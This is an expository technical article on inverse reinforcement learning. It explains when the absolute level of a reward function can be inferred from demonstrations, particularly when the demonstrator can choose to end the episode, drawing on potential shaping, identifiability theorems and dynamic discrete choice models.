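# Inferring the Level of a Reward Function When the Demonstrator Can End the Episode

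## What is the level of a reward, and when does it matter?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the recorded behaviour of an agent, such as a driver or a robot, to infer what it wants. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Two reward functions can agree entirely about which actions are better and differ only in level, so that one gives every action ten points more than the other. In many tasks, observing the agent can't distinguish two such functions, because both lead to the same behaviour. But if the agent can stop and chooses to continue, that choice gives some evidence of what an ordinary step is worth to it.

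### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning, the forward version of the problem, starts from a given reward and looks for good behaviour. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state, whose probabilities depend only on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

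G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy from then on. A perfectly rational agent always takes an action with the highest Q under the best possible policy.

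Real demonstrators slip, and a model that allows no mistakes breaks down at the first one. Much of the literature therefore assumes a softmax demonstrator, which chooses better actions more often but not always:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ), summing over all available actions a′.

The temperature λ sets how random the choices are. When choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one about 98% of the time at λ = 0.25, about 73% at λ = 1, and about 56% at λ = 4. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the formula from an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus, proportional to λ, for keeping its choices random. Q then includes future bonuses. As λ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes the perfect maximiser again. Economists also infer preferences from sequences of choices, in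 a field called dynamic discrete choice, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the two fields share this softmax model.

### From behaviour back to reward

The inverse problem is to infer r from observed states and actions, usually with γ and the way actions change states also known. Cao and colleagues trace it to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost can be inferred from optimal behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their two motives as modelling how humans and animals learn and obtaining a reward for building an agent that behaves well in a given domain. The second motive is strongest for tasks that people find easy to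 do but hard to score. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples.

A policy copied from a demonstrator fits the circumstances in which it was recorded. If the circumstances change, a sensible agent changes what it does, and an observer can predict how only by knowing its reward. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so a model fitted to the old rules misleads. A reward that only reproduces today's behaviour may therefore not be good enough.

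Many different rewards can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward that is the same constant everywhere, in a task without an end, makes every action optimal and so fits anything a perfect maximiser might do. Gleave and Toyer separate ambiguities that never alter optimal behaviour, such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number or applying potential shaping (a way of moving reward between states), from those that do alter it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. Whether changing the reward level alters optimal behaviour depends on the task.

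### The level, and a different thing called a baseline

The reward level is how good an ordinary step is in absolute terms. A constant shift adds the same number c to the reward of every step before the episode ends. This changes the level but not the differences between those rewards.

Some writers would call the level a baseline, and this invites confusion, because "baseline" already has a settled meaning in policy-gradient training, where a program improves a policy by repeatedly nudging its parameters towards higher reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe how this works for language models. The trainer samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each response as a whole, and subtracts a baseline, commonly the group's mean score. Responses above the mean become more likely and those below it less likely. Subtracting a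 number that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the exact gradient where it was, because the terms that multiply the number average to zero. The benefit is less noise in the estimate. (The group mean does include the response in question, but in the standard estimator this only rescales the gradient by a fixed factor. Han and Hu also show that the invariance can fail when engineers truncate or clip the weights that correct for sampling from a slightly different model.)

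The trainer subtracts this variance-reducing baseline once per response, so a long answer and a short one lose the same amount, and the objective doesn't come to favour either. A constant shift is instead applied at every step. Han and Hu treat writing a response as a decision process in which each token, a word or piece of a word, is one action, and the model ends the episode by emitting an end-of-sequence token. Adding c to the reward of every token would add c times the length of the response to the total, which would favour longer answers if c is positive and shorter ones if c is negative.

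### The arithmetic of a constant shift

Suppose first that the episode never ends and that γ is below 1. Adding c to every reward adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ)

to the return, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1 every policy gains exactly 10, and the best policy before the shift is still the best. The softmax demonstrator does not change either. Every Q in the formula rises by the same amount, which multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, and the factor cancels. Given unlimited data from such a task, an observer still could not recover the level.

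If the agent stops after T steps, the sum breaks off and the shift is worth

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ),

or simply cT when γ = 1. This depends on T. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1 an episode of two steps gains 1.9, one of ten steps gains about 6.5, and one of fifty steps about 9.9. Imagine an agent choosing between a two-step plan with a return of 1 and a ten-step plan with a return of 4. It prefers the longer plan. Now subtract 1 from the reward of every step: the short plan falls to −0.9 and the long one to about −2.5, and the preference reverses. The reversal sets in once the subtraction passes roughly 0.65 per step. Smaller shifts leave this particular choice alone, so the arithmetic shows only that a shift can change behaviour, and how large it must be depends on the options.

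Whether the shift matters depends on whether the agent's actions can affect the episode length T. If all courses of action from a state last equally long, the shift is again the same for all of them and doesn't change how they compare. If they can last for different numbers of steps, the task is variable-length.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a very clean example. An agent moves about a grid of cells and receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, where the episode ends. There is no discounting. A route of d steps returns −d, so the best policy takes a shortest route. Now raise the reward per step from −1 to +1. A route of d steps returns d, a detour of ten steps earns ten points more, and every optimal policy avoids the goal for ever. Discounting does not rescue the original task: with γ = 0.9 a five-step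 route to the goal now returns about 4.1, against 10 for endless wandering. Yet nothing has changed in how one move compares with another, since every move paid the same before the shift and every move pays the same after it. (Knox and colleagues use the example in a study of learning from human comparisons, where the same shift can go undetected.)

In this grid, the agent would still walk straight to the goal after a shift of +0.5, but a shift of exactly +1 would make all policies equally good. An observer who sees a perfectly rational agent take the shortest route can therefore rule out a reward of +1 per step but cannot tell −1 from −0.5.

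### What the agent gets for stopping

The turning point in the grid world is at zero because of a convention about what happens after the goal. To use one formula for both finite and infinite episodes, researchers usually treat ending as entering an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every later reward is zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) adopt this convention in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, as does Murphy. Adding c to the absorbing state's reward as well would raise every return by c/(1−γ), and the shift would again leave the optimal policy unchanged. Quitting can therefore reveal how good a step is only relative to what comes after the end.

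The absorbing state's reward need not be zero. Gleave and Toyer suggest treating a finished demonstration as an infinite one that repeats the absorbing state, whose reward the observer must learn like any other. They note that the learned reward tends to be low in tasks where the agent must stay "alive" and high in tasks where it needs to finish quickly.

A more general formulation gives the agent an exit payoff K, the value to it of ending the episode, including whatever follows. An absorbing state that gives reward k per step corresponds to K = k/(1−γ), and the usual convention corresponds to K = 0. For a person who leaves a job, K would include the value of the next job and any free time before it.

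Consider now the simplest decision in which K plays a part. A perfectly rational agent is in a single state that repeats. At each step it can stay, which pays r and brings it back to the same choice, or quit, which pays K at once. Staying for ever is worth r/(1−γ), so staying for ever beats quitting when r/(1−γ) > K, that is, when

r > (1−γ)K.

One might suspect that some compromise does better, such as staying for a while and then leaving. It does not. Staying for n steps and then quitting is worth

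r/(1−γ) + γⁿ(K − r/(1−γ)),

and as n grows this moves steadily from K towards r/(1−γ). If r/(1−γ) is the larger, every extra step helps and the agent never leaves. If K is the larger, every extra step hurts and it leaves immediately. Only at exact equality is it indifferent.

The quantity (1−γ)K is the exit payoff K expressed as a constant reward per step. With γ = 0.9 and K = 20, the agent stays only if the reward per step is more than 2. With K = −20, it stays even when each step gives −1, because leaving is equivalent to receiving −2 per step. A more patient agent with γ = 0.99 and K = 20 needs only more than 0.2 per step to stay, because future rewards count for more against the one-time payoff of 20. As γ approaches 1, the threshold goes to zero for any finite K, and the agent's choice depends only on the sign of r.

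This explains why a large reward at the goal does not by itself protect a task from the sign flip. Knox and colleagues also built a delivery task in which the episode ends when the agent reaches its destination, for +50, or hits a sheep, for −50. Each step on ordinary road gives −1, and some cells hold a permanent coin worth +1, so an agent that lingers on ordinary road can at best break even. Raising the level by 2 makes ordinary road without a coin worth +1 per step, so an undiscounted agent would rather circle forever than collect the 50. With γ = 0.99, the threshold next to the destination is 0.5 per step, so an agent earning +1 per step still stays out.

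### Endings that the agent chooses, and endings that it does not

The stay-or-quit rule applies where ending the episode is an action, like resigning or emitting the end-of-sequence token. Other episodes end because something happens to the agent. Suppose the episode ends with probability h at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent then collects the shift c at step t only if the episode has lasted that long, so the shift raises the expected return by c/(1−γ(1−h)). This increase is the same for every policy, so such an ending acts as extra discounting and gives no evidence of the level. Murphy interprets the discount factor itself this way, as the assumption that the interaction has probability 1−γ of ending at the next step.

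Often, though, the agent cannot choose to end the episode, but its actions affect the probability that it ends. The level of the reward can still matter in this case. Pardo and colleagues describe a driver stuck behind a queue of cars, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue advances the car one place with probability 50%. Overtaking advances it with probability 80% but carries a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Adding a bonus for every step survived would make staying in the queue more attractive, and adding a penalty for every step would favour overtaking.

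If every episode lasts exactly T steps, a constant shift in the reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it changes no choice, even when behaviour depends heavily on the time remaining. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent can wait in one state for no reward or jump to another for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best plan at any reward level is to wait and jump on the last step.

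A time limit may also not be part of the task. Researchers cut training runs short to save time or to vary the agent's experience. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for such experiments, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state, from truncation, which depends on the clock. In its example of a car racing round a track, termination after a certain number of laps means that the agent should drive exactly that many, whereas truncation means that it should drive as though the race went on. The distinction also matters for inferring rewards, because if a recording stops when the camera runs out of time, the demonstrator has not decided to quit, and an observer who assumes otherwise will set the step reward too low.

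A task with a time limit can still vary in length if the agent can finish early. In another grid from Pardo and colleagues, an episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches one of two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and standing still gives 0. An agent next to a goal should enter it at once. Without discounting, adding any positive constant to the reward at every step would make it better to stand beside the goal for two steps and enter on the third.

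## What can be recovered from demonstrations when nobody can quit?

A demonstrator that cannot quit acts forever or until a time limit. If the observer knows γ, λ and how actions change states, and has watched long enough to learn the exact policy, more demonstrations will not resolve any remaining uncertainty about the reward.

Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 that inferring a reward function from behaviour has no unique answer. Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treated this degeneracy, the existence of many rewards that fit one policy, as a key issue. The extreme case is a constant reward, which makes all behaviour optimal. An observer can also assign a reward of 1 to whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state and 0 to all the others. The demonstrator then collects the maximum reward at every step, so its policy is optimal, but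 the observer has learned nothing beyond the policy itself.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant reward has led people to think, wrongly, that rewards can never be recovered. The constant reward is a problem when the demonstrator is a perfect maximiser, because it makes all actions tie and a perfect maximiser may break ties in any way. A softmax demonstrator with a constant reward, and the same actions available in every state, would choose all of them equally often, so uneven behaviour rules out a constant reward. For softmax demonstrators, the remaining ambiguity has an exact form, which researchers first found while working on a different problem.

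### Potential shaping

Engineers who train agents sometimes add bonuses to the reward, to guide the agent towards its goal sooner. Careless bonuses backfire. As Grześ (2017) recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, a bonus in one area makes it profitable to visit that area again and again, unless leaving it carries a penalty. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

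γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each step from s to s′.

Suppose there are two states, home and office, with potentials 0 and 10, and γ = 0.9. The bonus is 9 for going to the office, −1 for each further step there, and −10 for going home. If an agent goes to the office and stays forever, it gains 9 and then loses 1 at every later step. The discounted losses sum to 9, so its total bonus is 0. The total is also 0 if the agent goes home on the next step, since it gains 9 and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9.

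The same cancellation happens on every endless path. The discounted sum of the bonuses adds and subtracts each potential once, except that of the starting state s₀, which it only subtracts, so the total is −Φ(s₀). The bonus therefore changes the value of every plan from s₀ by the same amount. Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a, so the best action and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other additive bonus preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

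This guarantees that an engineer can add such a bonus safely, but it also means that an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the bonus is part of what the demonstrator wants.

### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues show that, for a softmax demonstrator in a single environment, this blind spot is the whole of the problem. Write f for a candidate reward, to keep it apart from the demonstrator's true reward r. The value function of a softmax demonstrator satisfies

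V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summing over all actions a,

so the softmax formula becomes π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γE[V(s′)], the discounted value expected at the next state, any reward that explains the policy must have the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. By the theorem, it can replace V with any function v, and each v yields exactly one reward that has v as its value function and π as its policy. If f is computed from the formula using v, then f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Using this as Q in the equation for V gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), and the last term is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. Cao and colleagues show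 that this equation has no other solution when γ is below 1 by comparing v with any other solution at the states where the two differ most.

Replacing one v by another changes f by potential shaping, with Φ equal to minus the difference between them. The consequences can be drastic. Return to the home and the office, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let the demonstrator toss a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move. If v is 0 in both states, the formula gives a reward of log 0.5, about −0.69, for all four actions, and the demonstrator does not care where it is. If v is 0 at home and 10 at the office, the rewards are:

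- −0.69 for staying at home and −9.69 for travelling to the office;
- 0.31 for staying at the office and 9.31 for travelling home.

A demonstrator with these rewards hates the journey to work, but the value of being at the office exactly offsets this, so it also chooses by coin toss. No number of demonstrations can distinguish it from the other demonstrator.

Cao and colleagues give an intuition for the result by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves nk − n(k−1) = n free numbers, one for each state. The reward level is the only unknown in a task with a single state, but one of n unknowns in a larger task. They also ran a test on a random task with 10 states and 5 actions, where 40 known quantities had to determine 50 unknown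 ones. Their program had the exact policy and dynamics and started from six different random points. It reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not find the true reward.

The count also fits a recent method for language models. *IR³* (2026) infers a reward by comparing expert responses to a prompt with a baseline model's responses, and proves that the reward is identifiable up to one additive constant per prompt. Each prompt is like a separate state whose actions are whole responses. The data show how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, but not which prompts are good to receive.

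An algorithm must return a single reward, so it has to choose some v. Setting v = 0 gives f = λ log π. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses this reward to represent the whole class, then imposes a normalisation, an extra condition that singles out one member. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the value function as constant, as though the demonstrator considered only the present step. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a least-squares criterion and bounds the error of the estimate for a finite amount of data. Such a convention gives the statistician a definite target, but that target need not be the demonstrator's own reward, and its level in particular comes from the convention.

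### Perfect maximisers, and rewards that depend on luck

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove similar results for several sorts of data. They let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a, which introduces another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability. A reward of 4 for sun and 0 for rain averages 2, and so does a reward of 2 for either. The demonstrator cannot choose the weather, so it behaves the same way under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change to the reward S′-redistribution. They prove that a softmax policy determines the reward up to redistribution and potential shaping. The result also covers a variant of the softmax demonstrator that makes mistakes now but evaluates its actions as though it would make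 none later. If the reward depends only on s and a, potential shaping is the only remaining ambiguity.

A perfect maximiser reveals less, because its policy shows which actions are best but not by how much. Choose any function Ψ of the state, and then any reward R for which

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s) for the best actions, and less than Ψ(s) for all others.

Ψ is then the optimal value function under R, the best actions remain best, and the others may be worse by any positive amount. Skalse and colleagues call the change from the old reward to R an optimality-preserving transformation. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is a special case, so the scale is lost too. A softmax demonstrator reveals the scale through its mistakes. At λ = 1, it takes the best action about 2.7 times as often as an action that is worse by 1, and about 7.4 times as often as one that is worse by 2. An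 observer who does not know λ can recover these differences only as multiples of λ.

The theorem on perfect maximisers assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so an action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, the zero reward is again consistent with any demonstrations.

What can be recovered also depends on whether the observer knows the policy in every state or has only recorded runs. The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data from one known environment.

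| What the observer has | What it still cannot determine | Is the scale known? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect maximiser | Any optimality-preserving transformation | No |
| Recorded runs of a perfect maximiser | The same, and most of the reward in states it never visits | No |
| The policy of a softmax demonstrator | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes, if λ is |
| Recorded runs of a softmax demonstrator | The same, and the reward of unreachable transitions | Yes, if λ is |

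The second row includes "most of" because the rewards of unvisited states can't be so high that the demonstrator would have done better by leaving the usual path.

An observer who only wants a good policy for the environment where the demonstrations took place can ignore this ambiguity, because the demonstrator's best actions are also best under every remaining reward. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes, or when somebody treats the reward values as a description of what the demonstrator cares about. For example, the coin-tosser at the office may be indifferent or may be enduring a dreadful commute.

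### The reward level as a kind of shaping

A constant shift belongs to the same family. Give every state the same potential, Φ = −c/(1−γ). The bonus on every step is then

γΦ − Φ = −(1−γ)Φ = c.

With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the potential is −10 everywhere, so every return rises by −Φ(s₀) = 10, which agrees with the earlier sum for an endless task. The reward level is therefore one of the things we cannot recover if we know the reward only up to potential shaping.

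This argument needs an endless path. If the episode stops in state s_N after N steps, the bonuses stop too, and Grześ shows that they add up to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The new term depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent may be able to influence both. In his example, an agent can enter either of two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The agent should choose the second. With the bonus, however, the options are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

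Grześ's remedy is to set the potential Φ to zero wherever an episode stops. Ng and colleagues had left the bonus undefined for actions taken in a goal state, but an agent takes no actions there. The problem arises one step earlier, when the goal's potential enters the bonus for arriving. Skalse and colleagues include the remedy in their definition, which requires a potential function to be zero in every terminal state.

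To attempt a constant shift under this rule, let Φ = −c/(1−γ) in all ordinary states and Φ = 0 in the terminal state. A step between ordinary states gains c, as before. The step that ends the episode gains c/(1−γ), the discounted total of the extra reward the agent would have collected by going on for ever. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, ordinary steps gain 1 and the last step gains 10. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward per step has risen if the reward for ending has risen to match. Raising only the reward per step may change what the agent does.

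Requiring the potential Φ to be zero at terminal states excludes a constant shift c from potential shaping only where the agent's actions can change the expected number of remaining steps, with later steps discounted. The shift is still potential shaping if some Φ that is zero at the end satisfies γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = c for every state and action. This Φ must equal −c times the expected discounted number of remaining steps, so that number cannot depend on the agent's actions. If the episode ends by chance with probability h at each step, Φ = −c/(1−γ(1−h)) at every non-terminal state works. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, a potential that depends on the time left works.

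Recent theorems for tasks with a fixed deadline illustrate the exception. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to very general spaces of states and actions, with the potential set to zero after the last step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the finite version, with a final value of zero. Both include the terminal condition, but the constant still cannot be recovered because every course of action has the same number of steps left.

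### Watching more than one agent

Extra evidence can remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose the observer of the coin-tosser finds a second demonstrator with the same rewards but with γ = 0, so that it cares only about the present step. If the rewards are all equal, the second demonstrator also tosses a coin. If the rewards are the ones from the hated commute, it leaves home for the office about once in 8,000 steps and, once there, nearly always goes straight back. The two demonstrators can behave differently because Q combines the immediate reward with the value of the place the action leads to, and agents with different degrees of patience weight the two differently.

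Cao and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They write the formula for f once for each agent, with value functions v and ṽ. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates f and leaves nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values of v and ṽ. If these equations determine v and ṽ up to constants, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. The agents may differ in their discount factors, in how their actions change states, or in both.

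Whether the condition holds depends on how much actions affect the next state. If they have no effect, an agent picks the action with the best immediate reward at any discount factor, so a second discount factor adds nothing. In one special class, with quadratic rewards and a state that responds linearly to actions, two different discount factors always suffice. They also sufficed in the random task with 10 states, where the program was given the optimal policies for γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.25 and found the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points, with some numerical error. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the condition for two environments more compactly. Each environment has a set of invisible changes to the reward, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if constants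 are the only changes in both sets.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh earlier studied an observer who chooses the environments in which a perfect maximiser acts. They found that if the reward depends only on the state, the observer can choose environments that determine it up to scale and an additive constant.

These results assume that the discount factors are known, and mistakes about them can go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) used a grid search to test guesses at several experts' discount factors. In a toy domain with only two experts, every pair of guesses had a reward that fitted perfectly and was unique up to a constant, though not necessarily the true one. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors fitted. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning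 For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that the earlier identifiability results, including those of Cao and colleagues and of Skalse and colleagues, also all assume exponential discounting.

### State-only rewards and deadlines

One demonstrator can be enough if the observer is willing to restrict the reward. Suppose it depends on the state alone. Actions then differ only in where they lead, and the formula for f gives, for any two actions a and b in state s,

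λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ(E[v(s′)|a] − E[v(s′)|b]).

The demonstrator's choices now show how much it values one destination over another. The coin-tosser is equally likely to end up at home or at the office, and the hated commute can no longer explain this, so it must value the two equally.

For tasks without randomness in the transitions, Cao and colleagues say exactly when this is enough. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if a chain of links connects all the states. This condition fails for a king that must move one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard. Every move changes the color of its square, so it never chooses between a white destination and a black one. The observer can raise the reward of every black square by c and lower that of every white square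 by c/γ without changing any choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general condition in terms of potentials: only a constant Φ may produce a shaping bonus that is the same for all actions.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is a strong restriction. It fails, for example, for an agent that gets tired from walking, because that agent's reward depends on its actions. Most policies fit no state-only reward, so the observer can at least discover that the assumption is wrong.

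A deadline can also help an observer recover rewards. Kim and colleagues consider a softmax demonstrator that acts for a fixed number of steps under a reward that does not change with time. The demonstrator plans ahead when many steps remain but ignores the future on the last step, so an observer sees something like a series of agents with different horizons. If transitions are deterministic and there is a single starting state, the frequencies of whole paths reveal each path's total reward, up to a constant. Recovering the rewards of single actions from these totals requires paths that combine the actions in enough different ways. Cao and colleagues give mild conditions under which this is possible. If the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is long enough.

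Random transitions can prevent the inference. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, every action sends the agent to a completely random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The agent cannot steer towards that state, so it acts at random, and its demonstrations do not reveal the extra reward.

Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, give a test that is fast enough for practical use and checks whether a given task with a deadline allows the reward to be recovered up to a constant. They applied it to a five-by-five grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.9, with a deadline of 15 steps. The grid passed from every starting cell. It failed when they removed the option of staying in place, because the agent then alternates between the colours of a chessboard, as the king does.

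### Why the constant is left over

These methods compare two agents, or two moments, to detect changes in the reward that would otherwise go unnoticed. None of them can detect a constant c added to the reward at every step. As long as no agent can affect how long the episode lasts, adding c changes the value of all an agent's plans by the same amount, whatever its discount factor and the dynamics. Observing more environments doesn't help, because the policy in each would be the same for every c. Kim and colleagues therefore define even their strong form of identifiability as recovery up to a constant, which they regard as the best one could hope for.

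Assumptions can fix the level of the reward when the data do not. Shehab and colleagues show that exact recovery may be possible if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and no choice of weights makes that sum constant. For example, if hikers' reward is a weighted sum of only steepness and distance to water, a flat spot beside a lake has a reward of exactly zero. All other rewards are measured from that zero, which comes from the choice of features and not from the hikers. Similarly, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the solution is unique once the researcher has fixed an anchor, a reward assumed in advance and used as the reference for the rest.

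Cao and colleagues conclude that an observer can recover the reward function at best up to a constant without directly observing the agent's reward or value in at least one state. An exit provides such a state if the agent is free to take it and the observer knows its payoff.

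## When does a demonstrator's choice to quit reveal the reward level?

Suppose a softmax demonstrator can leave at any step for a payoff K that the observer knows, and it leaves about once in a hundred steps. Staying must then be worth much more to it than K, and the observer can use the softmax formula to calculate how much more from the quit rate. This calculation is a special case of a theorem from econometrics, where researchers had already encountered the same problem in dynamic discrete choice.

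### Dynamic discrete choice

A dynamic discrete choice model describes someone who repeatedly picks from a short list of options and whose picks affect what happens later. Economists use these models to study decisions such as those about retirement, education and fertility. The agent in the model makes no mistakes, and its choices look erratic only because it knows things the researcher doesn't. At each step, each action a has a reward r(s, a) plus a random shock ε(a), which the agent sees before choosing but the researcher never sees. For example, a worker who generally likes her job may have quarrelled with her manager that morning. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a).

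The softmax demonstrator of the earlier sections has no shocks and receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are the same if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with mean zero. Take λ = 1. A Gumbel variable centred at ν falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−(x−ν))). If there are several independent variables with centres ν₁, ν₂ and so on, the probability that all of them fall below x is the product,

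exp(−e^(−x) Σ e^(νᵢ)),

and this is again a Gumbel distribution, centred at log Σ e^(νᵢ). Before the shocks arrive, the best option is therefore worth log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) on average, which is the softmax demonstrator's V(s). A short integral shows that action a comes out best with probability exp(Q(s, a))/Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), which is the softmax formula. Both agents thus obey the same equation for Q. It has only one bounded solution when γ is below 1, so they behave identically, and no amount of recorded behaviour can tell them apart.

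The shocks need not have mean zero. Kang notes that a nonzero mean would shift all values by the same constant and leave the policy unchanged, which is true in an endless task. If the agent can quit, an average shock of 0.5 adds a constant 0.5 to the reward at every step and may change what the agent does. The simplest remedy is for the observer to count the average shock as part of each action's reward and, for quitting, as part of K.

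### Harold Zurcher's buses

The standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he either kept a bus's engine running, at an operating cost c(x) that rises with the mileage x, or replaced it. Replacement costs a fixed amount and resets the mileage to zero. Rust had ten years of monthly records and used those for 104 buses to work out which costs would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. He measured the cost of keeping an engine relative to replacement, the model's reference action.

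Rust's first model had no shocks, so in it Zurcher replaces every engine at exactly the same mileage. In the records, however, mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to about 387,000. Rust therefore added shocks to represent things Zurcher knew that were not in the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a workshop with no free bay.

Such a study doesn't reveal the level of Zurcher's costs, because replacing an engine restarts the process and never ends it. Rust points out that subtracting a constant from Zurcher's utility in every month leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so he set c(0) to zero by convention. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Rust divided mileage into 90 brackets, so there are 90 operating costs and one replacement cost to find, but the records supply only 90 replacement probabilities, which leaves the level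 undetermined.

Rust estimated the cost of the new engine, although Kang treats it as something the researcher specifies beforehand. The estimate was 11.7 units for the newer buses, where the size of the shocks sets the unit. Rust then used the company's figure of $9,499 per replacement to convert units into dollars, and concluded that monthly maintenance costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles. The known price set the scale of the costs, but the convention still set their level.

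### The anchor-action theorem

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that to determine utilities from choices, a researcher has to assume the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the current and future payoffs of one reference option. Given these assumptions, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data, but different assumptions lead to a different set that fits equally well. Their proof covers two periods and extends to any finite number.

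Kang gives a version for softmax demonstrators in endless tasks. It uses an anchor action a₀, whose reward the observer knows in every state, and the proof has three steps. (Kang sets the anchor's reward to zero and λ to 1; the equations below allow other values.)

The first step turns choice probabilities into differences of value. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula for two actions in the same state and subtracting gives

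Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) = λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(a₀|s).

The observer now knows how much better or worse each action is than the anchor. Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who published it in 1993.

The second step finds V. The softmax formula for the anchor alone says that Q(s, a₀) = V(s) + λ log π(a₀|s). By definition Q(s, a₀) is also r(s, a₀) + γE[V(s′)|s, a₀]. Setting the two equal gives

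V(s) = r(s, a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)|s, a₀].

V is the only unknown in this equation, which has the same form as the equation for the value of an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives r(s, a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) at each step. The equation has only one solution. If two functions satisfied it, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = γE[D(s′)|s, a₀]. The maximum of |D| would then be at most γ times itself, so D would be zero.

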